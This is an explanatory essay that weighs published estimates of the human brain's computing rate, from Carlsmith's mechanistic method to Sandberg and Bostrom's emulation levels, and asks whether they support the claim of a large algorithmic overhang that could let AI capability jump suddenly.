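# Human brain compute estimates and the case for a large algorithmic overhang

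## What is the argument that brains reveal a large algorithmic overhang?

The algorithmic overhang argument in AI forecasting starts from the claim that a human brain learns general intelligence with far less computation than companies now spend on training AI models. Its proponents conclude that a much better learning algorithm must be possible. If somebody finds that algorithm, existing chips could run far more capable systems almost at once. The *algorithmic overhang* is this unused potential of existing chips. A *sudden jump* is a large rise in AI capability within weeks or months that comes from a new algorithm and needs no new chips.

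The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil originally used estimates of the brain's computation to predict when computer hardware would become equivalent to a brain. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, a summary of his study for the funder Open Philanthropy, repeated the basic objection to such forecasts, which is that hardware needs software, and the right software might be very hard to create. The overhang argument relies on the same dependence on software. If brain-equivalent hardware already exists, only missing software holds capability back, and capability could rise abruptly when that software appears.

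### Counting computation

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measure an amount of computation, while FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measure a rate. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so figures three orders of magnitude apart differ by a factor of a thousand. For scale, Carlsmith cited a V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 and performs up to 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion and performs about 4×10^17 FLOP/s.

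Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well. This takes much more compute than running the finished model, because training involves running the model many times. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, trained on about 5 million games. A model's *training compute* is the total FLOP used in training. A brain has no separate training phase, since it learns while it acts, so researchers estimate how many FLOP/s it performs and multiply that by the time a person spends growing up and learning. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain working at 10^15 FLOP/s would have a *lifetime-learning budget* of 10^24 FLOP.

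Neurons do not do floating-point arithmetic, and "the brain's FLOP/s" can mean more than one thing. Carlsmith compared the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge available to study is made of steel. An engineer could work out a number of bricks that would do the same job, but that would not reveal the smallest number needed, and the question of how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to has no clear answer. Carlsmith's figures are *sufficiency estimates*, meaning rates that he judged enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software.

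Other researchers estimate an *emulation cost*, the computing rate needed to simulate the brain's biology at a chosen level of detail. The two estimates can differ greatly. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, illustrates the difference in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate, transistor by transistor, a pocket calculator multiplying them. Both methods give the same answer, but the simulation is slower by orders of magnitude.

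### Energy, data and compute

The claim that brains are more efficient than AI can refer to several measures. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* separates energy, space, speed, computation and data. Energy efficiency depends on how many joules a system uses, data efficiency on how many examples it needs to learn, and compute efficiency on how many operations it performs. Only compute efficiency matters to the overhang argument, which is about how much capability a fixed stock of chips could produce.

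The most familiar comparison is energy use. An adult brain runs on roughly 20 watts, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, and Google researchers point out in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* that brains learn over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than large AI models consume. But wattage alone doesn't establish how much computation a brain does, because 20 watts is compatible with almost any operation count. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10^13 operations per second, each uses two trillionths of a joule; if it performs 10^17, each uses ten thousand times less.

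Even in a computer, energy use is a poor measure of how much arithmetic is done. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take roughly 64,000 times as much. Shortening the distance that data travels from memory would therefore reduce the energy used by a training run, but the run would still need the same number of FLOP.

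People also seem to learn from far less data than AI models do. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, estimated in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person takes in about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. But a learner can need less data without needing less computation. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) reports that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training once on four times as much text. A developer who does this needs a quarter of the data but saves no computation. The same post describes other techniques that get more out of each example by using extra computation, which can make a learner more data-efficient but less compute-efficient. Byrnes, commenting on the post, wrote that his low estimate of AI's compute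 needs rests mainly on guessing how much computation the brain does, and only secondarily on how few examples people need.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the research group Epoch AI measured compute efficiency by training small language models with and without particular improvements and estimating how much more compute the unimproved version would need to reach the same error. A gain of 2x means the improved version needs half the compute. The *efficiency gap* between two learning algorithms is how many times more compute one needs than the other to reach the same capability. Proponents of a large overhang believe that the gap between brains and deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, is several orders of magnitude.

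### The premises

The argument has five steps:

1. A human brain reaches general intelligence with some amount of computation.
2. Current AI training uses much more computation, for no greater generality.
3. So a far more efficient learning algorithm exists.
4. People or AI systems can find it.
5. Once they find it, it will run on chips already built, and AI capability will jump.

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025) is the clearest current statement of the argument. Byrnes expects that large language models (LLMs) will never become artificial general intelligence (AGI) as he defines it. For example, he expects that they will never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human intervention. He expects a different kind of AI, with a learning algorithm like the brain's, to reach AGI with "frighteningly little" training compute, which he guesses is a thousandth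 of what LLM training used in 2022.

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He thinks the whole cortex is more or less one learning algorithm. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and starts out with random settings. Together with a few neighbouring structures, it learns vision, language, movement and scientific reasoning.

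For readers who doubt that the cortex is so uniform, Byrnes makes a similar argument about the whole brain. The brain's design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet this one design, without modification, produced farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which is straightforwardly connected to life on the African savannah. Nobody knows how it works. Dozens of theories conflict about what the cortical layers do, and the simulations based on them are toy models. Byrnes argues that a correct and complete theory would let programmers build something that does what the cortex does.

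The human brain is good evidence that powerful learning algorithms remain undiscovered, but much weaker evidence that they need little compute. The case for a far more efficient algorithm depends on an estimate of how much compute the brain uses. Suppose neuroscientists established that matching the cortex takes 10^22 FLOP/s. The cortex would still prove that a different algorithm exists, but a lifetime of learning would take 10^31 FLOP, far more than any AI developer has used for a training run, so the brain would not prove that a more efficient method exists.

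The argument also assumes that an algorithm that works well on neurons would work well on silicon, which might not be true. Byrnes grants that either kind of hardware could be far better than the other at running the same algorithm. He suspects that some of the difference favours chips, because he regards the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, as a massive workaround for the slowness of biological signals.

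The claim that AI training uses more computation "for no greater generality" compares both computation and generality. A brain compute estimate can provide the brain's figure for the first comparison, but it doesn't measure generality, and judgements of generality depend on the test. An LLM may know more than any individual and still fail Byrnes's test if it cannot carry out a long, open-ended project by itself.

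Byrnes also noticed that the ratio of training computation to running computation is about seven orders of magnitude lower for brains than for an extrapolation from the language models of early 2023. This difference does not depend on the brain's rate of computation, and he wrote that he had no great explanation for it. It suggests that brains and LLMs learn in very different ways, but it does not show which uses less computation in total, because a brain that took enough computation to run could have a low ratio and still use an enormous amount overall.

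### Can anyone find the algorithm?

One objection to the fourth premise is that AI companies have every incentive to look for a better algorithm, so somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom go undiscovered for years after people could have built them, but he lists a few exceptions, including wheeled suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also mentions the study of cause and effect in statistics, which stayed confused for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. These cases make it plausible that a simple idea remains undiscovered, but they give little indication of when someone will find it. Byrnes loosely guesses that the next kind of AI will take 5 to 25 years.

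Another of his examples was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that remained unproven in June 2025 despite a $1 million prize. He argued that a proof can take enormous work to find and still look elegant in hindsight. AI systems might do the searching for a better learning algorithm, but Byrnes doubted this because he expected LLMs to remain research aids, like software libraries and search engines. If LLMs could make such discoveries, the fourth premise would be easier to believe. The second would be harder to defend, because it would be less obvious that training had given LLMs nothing beyond human generality.

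### Algorithmic and hardware overhangs

Writers on AI often use "hardware overhang" for a closely related situation. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as having enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time developers produce the software, so that a great many can exist as soon as the first one does.

A hardware overhang can occur without a breakthrough in learning. If a company spent billions of dollars training a model by present methods, and the finished model could run on a single chip, millions of copies could be at work soon afterwards. An algorithmic overhang is the gap between the algorithms people use and a better one they have yet to find, which would accomplish more with the same chips. The two can occur together, as in the scenario Byrnes describes, where the new algorithm can be trained on modest hardware and many chips that could run it already exist.

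Writers use different names for this kind of overhang. The 2021 forum post *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang* made an argument from the brain much like Byrnes's, and predicted that the brain's core learning algorithm would fit in a handful of scientific papers. A commenter objected that Byrnes had called the same situation a "hardware overhang", and the post's author agreed that "hardware-ahead-of-algorithms overhang" would be clearer.

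In chess, better software revealed unused capability in old computers. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern chess program Stockfish plays at the same level on an ordinary 1994 PC processor. PCs of the mid-1990s could therefore have played championship chess with the right program, but programmers took many years of gradual improvement to write it.

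The LessWrong entry *Computing overhang* has a larger example, from a 2010 report by US presidential science advisers. Between 1988 and 2003, a benchmark problem in production planning became 43 million times faster to solve, and better algorithms accounted for a factor of about 43,000. Spread evenly over fifteen years, the algorithmic gain is slightly more than a doubling each year, so a large overhang can shrink gradually. The 2021 post allowed up to ten years between publication of the brain's algorithm and its use at scale, which is much too slow for a sudden jump. Byrnes expects the last stage to take two years at most, but the main reply to his post was that weaker and more expensive versions of the new algorithm would come first and make the rise more gradual.

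### What a brain compute estimate can settle

An estimate of the brain's computation bears on the first, second and fifth premises. It gives the amount of computation a brain uses to reach general intelligence. Comparing that amount with the computation used in AI training shows whether training really uses more, and by how much, which determines the size of the more efficient algorithm's advantage in the third premise. The estimate also helps to show whether existing chips are fast enough to run a system as capable as a brain. It does not show whether anyone can find the algorithm, because a researcher who knew that 10^14 FLOP/s was enough to match the brain would still not know which operations to perform.

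Published estimates of the brain's computation run from about 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, a factor of a trillion. Over 10^9 seconds, that gives a lifetime-learning budget of between 10^22 and 10^34 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4, which Byrnes uses as his benchmark for 2022, took about 2×10^25 FLOP to train. On the lowest estimate, that equals two thousand human lifetimes of learning, which leaves a large gap for a better algorithm to close. On the highest, a single lifetime takes 500 million times as much computation as GPT-4's training did, so there is no such gap.

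The hardware required varies as widely, from a tenth of a V100 for the lowest rate to 25 million Fugakus for the highest. Some of this spread reflects uncertainty about the brain, and some comes from treating sufficiency estimates and emulation estimates as if they measured the same thing. A sufficiency estimate of 10^25 FLOP/s would leave the second premise without support, but an emulation estimate that high would not refute it, since simulating a brain's biology may take far more computation than learning what a brain learns.

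## How do researchers reach estimates of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second?

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) found it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks. He reached this range using what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates how many signals pass between brain cells each second and how much arithmetic a computer would need to reproduce the effect of each one.

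He then compared the range with estimates from other methods. The functional method takes a task that both a computer and some part of the brain can do, and scales the computing power the computer needs up to the size of the whole brain. The communication method uses the rate at which the brain moves information. He also considered a much higher upper bound, based on the Landauer limit, which is the minimum energy physically needed to erase information.

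### Counting spikes

A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down its output fibre, the axon, to junctions with other cells called synapses. At a synapse, the spike can release chemicals that raise or lower the voltage of the receiving neuron. If that voltage crosses a threshold, the receiving neuron fires too. Carlsmith reasoned that a process inside a cell matters to behaviour only if it changes the signals the cell sends. A model that gets the signals right can therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry. The main calculation multiplies three quantities:

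| Quantity | Low | High | Spread in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10^14 | 10^15 | 1 |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| Result in FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 | 4 |

The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, and most estimates give each one an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, for a total of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Synapses are harder to count than neurons because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay shortly after death. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses a narrower range of 1.8 to 3.2×10^14 synapses, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

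Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living animals usually show rates between 0.01 and 10. The experts Carlsmith consulted tended to use 1 to 10. He chose a lower range mainly because spikes use so much energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for an average of only 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or 0.94 on assumptions that all understate the energy a spike uses. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body does. Recordings may also exaggerate the average, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. One estimate is that more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings may miss them.

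Earlier authors often assumed much higher firing rates. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal to get about 10^17 operations per second. That matches the top of Carlsmith's range, but Bostrom assumes frequent signals that are simple to reproduce, while Carlsmith's figure assumes rare signals that each take 100 FLOP. Combining Bostrom's firing rate with Carlsmith's other quantities would give 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith considers 100 spikes per second too high but thinks 10 is possible, which would raise the top of his range tenfold.

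Multiplying the average number of synapses by the average firing rate also assumes that the two are uncorrelated across neurons, as AI Impacts points out. If neurons with more synapses fire more often, the calculation underestimates the number of spikes reaching synapses, and if they fire less often, it overestimates that number. Carlsmith also raises the possibility that a brain with 10,000 synapses per neuron could not sustain the higher firing rates, in which case his highest figures for synapses and firing rate could not both be right.

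### How much arithmetic each spike needs

The low figure of 1 FLOP per spike comes from the simplest model of a synapse, in which each synapse has a weight, the amount an arriving spike changes the receiving neuron's voltage. To reproduce this, a computer adds the weight to a running total. Artificial neural networks first multiply the weight by an activity level, but a spike either arrives or does not, so no multiplication is needed. Estimates of how finely synaptic strengths and neuron voltages can vary run from less than 1 bit to about 7 bits, so Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate for the addition, compared with the 32 bits of a standard FLOP.

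In real synapses, the effect of a spike builds up and fades over some milliseconds, and its timing can influence when the receiving neuron fires. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP per spike for this. Synapses are also unreliable, and the chance that a spike releases any chemical ranges from less than 10% at some to more than 90% at others. Carlsmith expected imitating this randomness to take little compute, though the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told him it was an open question whether the brain uses it in more complex ways. The high figure of 100 FLOP covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves a margin for whatever else the simple model misses, but nobody has shown experimentally that 100 is enough.

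Both figures assume that a computer does no work for a synapse until a spike arrives. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals. If a program updated 10^14 to 10^15 synapses every millisecond, even 1 FLOP per update would come to 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Counting only spikes therefore lowers the estimate by three to four orders of magnitude, about the width of Carlsmith's range. Counting this way is reasonable if nothing important happens at a synapse between spikes, but otherwise the whole range could be too low.

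A computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. This can take about as much compute as simulating the synapses, even though there are at least a thousand synapses for every neuron, because a simulation may check each neuron a thousand times a second, while a given synapse receives a spike once a second or less. The simplest case is a ReLU, a function in artificial networks that passes on positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. Computing one 100 times a second for each of 10^11 neurons takes 10^13 FLOP/s. A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many firing patterns of real neurons, takes 13 FLOP per millisecond per neuron, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents that cross a neuron's membrane, takes about 10^17 FLOP/s. Far more detailed neuron models exist and take far more compute,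 but Carlsmith's best guess is that even the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more than the brain's tasks require.

The evidence that simple models suffice is encouraging but limited. In 2005 Romain Brette and Wulfram Gerstner used a simple model to predict 96% of the spikes of a more detailed one to within 2 milliseconds. That is impressive only if the detailed model is accurate. Researchers who test models on real neurons often keep the cells in a dish and inject current into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites, the branches that receive most of a neuron's input. Carlsmith compares the problem to predicting conversation, where a program could forecast turn-taking, volume and common sounds quite well without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

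No one has confirmed the method on a complete nervous system either. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. He did not think a lack of computing power was the main obstacle. But without a working simulation, nobody can find out which details a model can safely leave out.

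### The allowance for learning

Experience changes the brain's synapses, and a computer that matched the brain would have to reproduce those changes. This matters especially to the overhang argument, which is about how much compute learning requires. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, the same as for transmitting the signal, so learning does not widen his range. Strictly, adding transmission, firing and learning would give about 3×10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s, but he considered that misleadingly precise.

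One reason for a modest allowance is that many of the physical changes are slow. Over two weeks, adult mice lose and regrow only 3% to 5% of their dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit. Such changes are rare compared with the 10^13 or more spikes that reach synapses every second, so a modest allowance could cover them even if each took a great deal of computation. But some changes are much faster, and even a slow change may depend on chemical activity that a computer would have to track continuously.

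Known learning rules also take little compute. Under a Hebbian rule, a synapse grows stronger or weaker according to the activity of the two neurons it connects, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, needs a backward pass through the network that takes about as much compute as the forward pass. In Lennie's figures, ordinary signalling uses more than half the energy of the neocortex, so if energy use tracks computation, learning should likewise no more than double the total. Carlsmith called this last inference naive, because some processes that use very little energy take a lot of compute to simulate.

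Proponents of the overhang argument should be cautious about the comparison with known learning rules, because the compute those rules need is weak evidence of how much an undiscovered one would need. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording, for example, suggested to Carlsmith that the brain may learn by tuning its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane. The brain has many more ion channels than synapses, so such learning could need far more compute than the allowance. An undiscovered rule could equally need little compute. Carlsmith counted learning among the largest uncertainties in the method.

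### Glia and other signals

Brain cells also communicate without ordinary synapses. Carlsmith asked whether reproducing each of these other forms of signalling would add much to an estimate that already covers spikes and learning. A signal can be vital to behaviour and still take little computation. Neuropeptides, for example, are large molecules that drift between cells and affect whole groups of neurons at once, and a neuron may need to fire several hundred times to release a single packet of them. Neurons also create weak electric fields, but these shift a neighbour's voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts, while a resting neuron needs a change of about 15 millivolts to fire.

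There is a stronger case for including glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. In zebrafish, star-shaped glia called astrocytes accumulate evidence that the fish's current actions are not working, and then trigger a change of behaviour. The brain has about one glial cell per neuron, according to better counts than those behind the long-held belief that it has ten. If simulating a glial cell took as much computation as simulating a neuron, including glia would at most roughly double the estimate, which is a tiny change compared with a range of four orders of magnitude. One study also estimated that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

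The case for ignoring gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells, is weaker. They seem to be rarer than ordinary synapses, but they can pass signals continuously, so a simulation might have to update them every millisecond. Unless they are about a thousand times rarer than synapses, those updates could take more compute than processing all the spikes. Carlsmith left them out mainly because neuroscientists treat their role in processing information as minor.

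### Why Byrnes prefers the low end

Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* starts from Carlsmith's calculation and lowers its inputs. Byrnes thinks 10^13 to 10^14 spikes reach synapses each second, instead of up to 10^15, and he allows only 1 FLOP for each. The bottom of his range, 10^13 FLOP/s, corresponds to 10^14 synapses that each receive one spike every ten seconds.

Byrnes bases the figure of 1 FLOP partly on a theory about the cortex's main type of neuron. According to this theory, the neuron's dendrites combine signals by simple logic, "basically just some ANDs and ORs", which would take much less than 1 FLOP per spike. He suspects that the synapses do other things as well, so he treats the theory as only suggestive.

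He argues more broadly that the mechanistic method estimates the computing power needed to simulate neurons, rather than the computing power needed to run the algorithm they carry out, which is what matters. He suspects that simulating neurons is wasteful, like simulating a pocket calculator's transistors to do a sum. He also gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. Imitating it perfectly required a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster, but less faithful imitations had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

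Carlsmith makes the same point with a V100 graphics chip, which has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. An engineer who did not understand the chip might count 1 FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2×10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, 200,000 times fewer.

Modelling every neuron may be similarly wasteful. Recordings suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten independent dimensions. One explanation is that individual neurons are noisy, so the brain uses many of them to represent a single value reliably. A digital computer could store that value once. Carlsmith therefore thinks less than 10^13 FLOP/s might be enough.

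But these examples don't show how large the saving would be for a brain. For the consoles and chips, the factor ranges from about ten to several hundred thousand, depending on how faithful the simulation is and how small the simulated parts are. Engineers can calculate the factor for a chip because they know which operations it is carrying out, but nobody knows this for the brain. Byrnes suggests a reduction by a factor of perhaps 100, which he says he offers without justification. Applied to his own range, this would give 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s, though he defends 10^14, which he thinks is more than enough. Carlsmith notes that an estimate at the wrong level of detail can also be too low, because a simplified model might not be able to do what the brain does.

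### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the layer of tissue in the eye that carries out the first stage of vision. About a million fibres carry its output to the brain, and Moravec assumed that each one signals edges or movement in one small patch of the visual field. In his experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations, and he assumed ten images per second. Multiplying these figures gives 10^9 calculations per second for the retina. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the retina, which Moravec rounded to 100,000, giving 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

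The estimate for the whole brain depends on the measure used to scale up from the retina. By Carlsmith's figures, the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Moravec's figure for the retina therefore gives anything from 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second for the brain. Moravec preferred to scale by mass and volume because retinal neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, who studies brain emulation, preferred neuron counts because the two tissues have different structures.

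The figure for the retina may also be too low, because the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It anticipates where moving objects will be, adapts to changes in light and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. Researchers have since trained artificial networks to predict the spikes of retinal cells. Carlsmith estimated that these networks would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s at the scale of a whole retina, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaling that up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

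Carlsmith took the higher numbers as weak evidence that his main range might be too low. The researchers had not established how small a network could do the same job, and predicting every spike may take much more computation than giving an animal useful vision. He was also unsure that the retina is typical of the brain, because it specialises in one set of tasks, its signals flow mostly in one direction, and it probably changes less with experience.

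### Comparing image recognition with visual cortex

Another version of the functional method uses artificial networks that label photographs. One such network, EfficientNet-B2, uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, and its top five labels include the correct one about 95% of the time, which is roughly human accuracy. People can recognise about ten images a second, and running the network at that speed takes about 10^10 FLOP/s.

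To turn this into an estimate for the whole brain, Carlsmith had to guess what share of the brain does the same job, and how much larger the network would have to be to recognise images as reliably as people do. His middle case assumes that the job uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, that the visual cortex contains 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, and that a fully human-level network needs 100 times as much compute to run. This gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Other plausible guesses gave figures from 10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

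There is some reason to compare image classifiers with the visual cortex, since a model built on a network trained to label images explained about half of the predictable variation in the firing of neurons in a monkey's primary visual cortex. But the visual cortex does much more than label images. In mice, its neurons also respond to the animal's own movements and to where it believes it is in a maze. Carlsmith worried that asking what share of the cortex an image classifier replaces might be like asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The question may have no sensible answer, rather than one that is hard to measure.

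The estimate also depends on the choice of task. A network that locates and names the objects in a picture takes about 300 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. Carlsmith gave all these estimates less weight than the mechanistic ones. He concluded only that his main range was probably not much too low, because getting an estimate well above 10^17 from image recognition requires rather extreme assumptions.

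Functional estimates have two further weaknesses as evidence for an overhang. They depend on how efficient AI programs are when the estimate is made, so if somebody invents a network that labels images equally well with a tenth of the computation, the estimate for the brain falls tenfold even though the brain has not changed. They also leave out most of the computation needed for learning. EfficientNet-B2's weights stay fixed while it labels images, whereas the visual cortex keeps changing. ResNet-152, an older image-recognition network, took about a billion times as much computation to train as to label one image. Multiplying a functional estimate by 30 years therefore gives the computation needed to run a trained system for that long, which may differ greatly from the computation needed for learning.

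The engineer Eric Drexler made similar comparisons in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He estimated that a speech-recognition system running at 10^9 FLOP/s does work that occupies more than 0.1% of the brain, which implies less than 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He also compared a translation system running at 10^11 FLOP/s with 1% of the brain, which gave 10^13 FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes his conclusion that the brain's "basic functional capacity" is less than 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check these figures, and he expected them to have the same problems as his own comparison with visual cortex. The translation figure depends on whether 1% is the right share.

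### Measuring communication

Computers spend much of their time moving data, and the brain devotes a large part of its energy and volume to the axons that carry its signals. AI Impacts argued that the brain's communication is easier to estimate than its computation, because spikes carry most of the long-distance traffic and researchers can count them. It used a supercomputer benchmark, traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how quickly a machine can search a large network of points and connections. It treated neurons as the points and synapses as the connections, then multiplied 1.8×10^14 to 3.2×10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second to get 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS.

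To convert TEPS into FLOP/s, AI Impacts used data on eight supercomputers, which performed a fairly constant number of floating-point operations, about 500 to 600, for each connection they could traverse. If brains have the same ratio, 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS corresponds to about 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts had not investigated whether they do.

The communication method and the mechanistic method both multiply synapses by firing rates to get the number of spikes that reach synapses each second, so the communication method is not an independent check on synapse counts or firing rates. The methods differ only in how many FLOP they assign to each spike. Carlsmith used 1 to 100, based on what a synapse might do. AI Impacts used about 500, based on how engineers balanced arithmetic and data movement in supercomputers. The communication method gives a higher estimate because of this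 ratio, which may have nothing to do with brains.

Comparing communication gives a much lower figure. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, estimated that the brain moves about 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. A V100 can move 10^12 bytes per second within the chip and 3×10^11 to and from other chips. If the brain compares with the chip in computation as it does in communication, it performs no more than about 10^14 FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not checked these figures and gave them little weight. He noted that including memory would raise the estimate, because a V100 holds far less than the brain's synapses might.

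### How independent are the estimates?

Many published figures fall between 10^13 and 10^17, but much of this agreement comes from repeating the same calculation. Carlsmith lists nine estimates, published from 1989 to 2017, that multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate and assign some amount of computation to each spike. They differ mainly in the numbers they use, so all nine are wrong if a spike at a synapse is the wrong thing to count.

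The parts of Carlsmith's own range are not independent either. His estimates for transmission, firing and learning each come out at roughly 10^13 to 10^17, but he began with 1 FLOP per spike and then noted that a margin of 10 to 100 times would cover many of the complications in each area. The functional method is the most independent of the three methods because it does not rely on counting synapses or spikes. But it depends so heavily on guessed proportions that it can support almost any figure in the range.

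Carlsmith, whose academic background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts. He chose them for their relevant expertise and willingness to talk, without trying to form a representative sample. Other experts had recommended some of them, and some had professional connections to the project. He warned that this approach probably favoured people sympathetic to lower estimates. The study grew out of arguments by Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei suggested the one-addition model of a synapse and several of the reasons for expecting other processes to add little, although Carlsmith's conclusions are his own. Several of the experts admitted that opinions on the subject, sometimes including their own, depend a good deal on gut feeling and on the assumptions of the tradition in which a scientist trained.

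Later writers have built on these numbers without measuring anything new. Carlsmith's best guess for one type of brain-like model is around 10^15 FLOP/s, the middle of his range on a logarithmic scale. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used his analysis to study when developers could train various kinds of AI, and Byrnes got a lower figure by changing some of the inputs. A forecast that uses Carlsmith's 10^15 also relies on his assumption that synapses need no computation between spikes, and on his guess about how much computation learning requires. One real test, which Carlsmith proposed as an ambitious project, would be to simulate a simple animal such as *C. elegans* accurately enough to reproduce its behaviour, then remove detail until the simulation fails.

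## What do estimates of 10^18 to 10^25 operations per second measure?

Most estimates between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s are of the compute needed to emulate a brain, which rises with how much biological detail the simulation includes. The best-known figures come from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical report on what it would take to scan a person's brain and build software that behaves like the original.

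An emulation has to reproduce the chain of cause and effect inside the brain, down to some level of detail, as well as the behaviour it produces. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the real memory or report that there wasn't one. The overhang argument doesn't require an emulation, because a system could match human abilities without containing anybody's memories or working as a brain does.

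Emulation also requires little understanding of how the brain thinks. A programmer could run the model from a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours, without knowing why any circuit is arranged as it is. The overhang argument is about the opposite situation, in which somebody has worked out the algorithm and can leave out everything else. An emulation estimate is therefore roughly the amount of compute needed to copy the brain without knowing its algorithm.

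### The emulation levels

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from broad mental functions down to quantum physics. For most levels, they estimate operations per second by multiplying the number of items to be updated, the number of operations per update and the number of updates per second. The table shows five of these levels.

| Level | What the model tracks | Items | FLOP per update | Updates per second | Listed FLOP/s |
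|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analog network population | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| Spiking neural network | Each neuron's spikes and the state of each synapse | 10^15 | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in small sections of each neuron | 10^15 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | The above, plus about 100 chemicals in each section | 10^18 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
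| Single molecules | The position and movement of every molecule | 10^25 | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

A spiking network can treat a neuron as a point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. An electrophysiological model divides the neuron's branches into thousands of short sections, called compartments, and calculates how current flows through each one. A metabolome-level model uses ten times as many compartments and tracks the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals in each.

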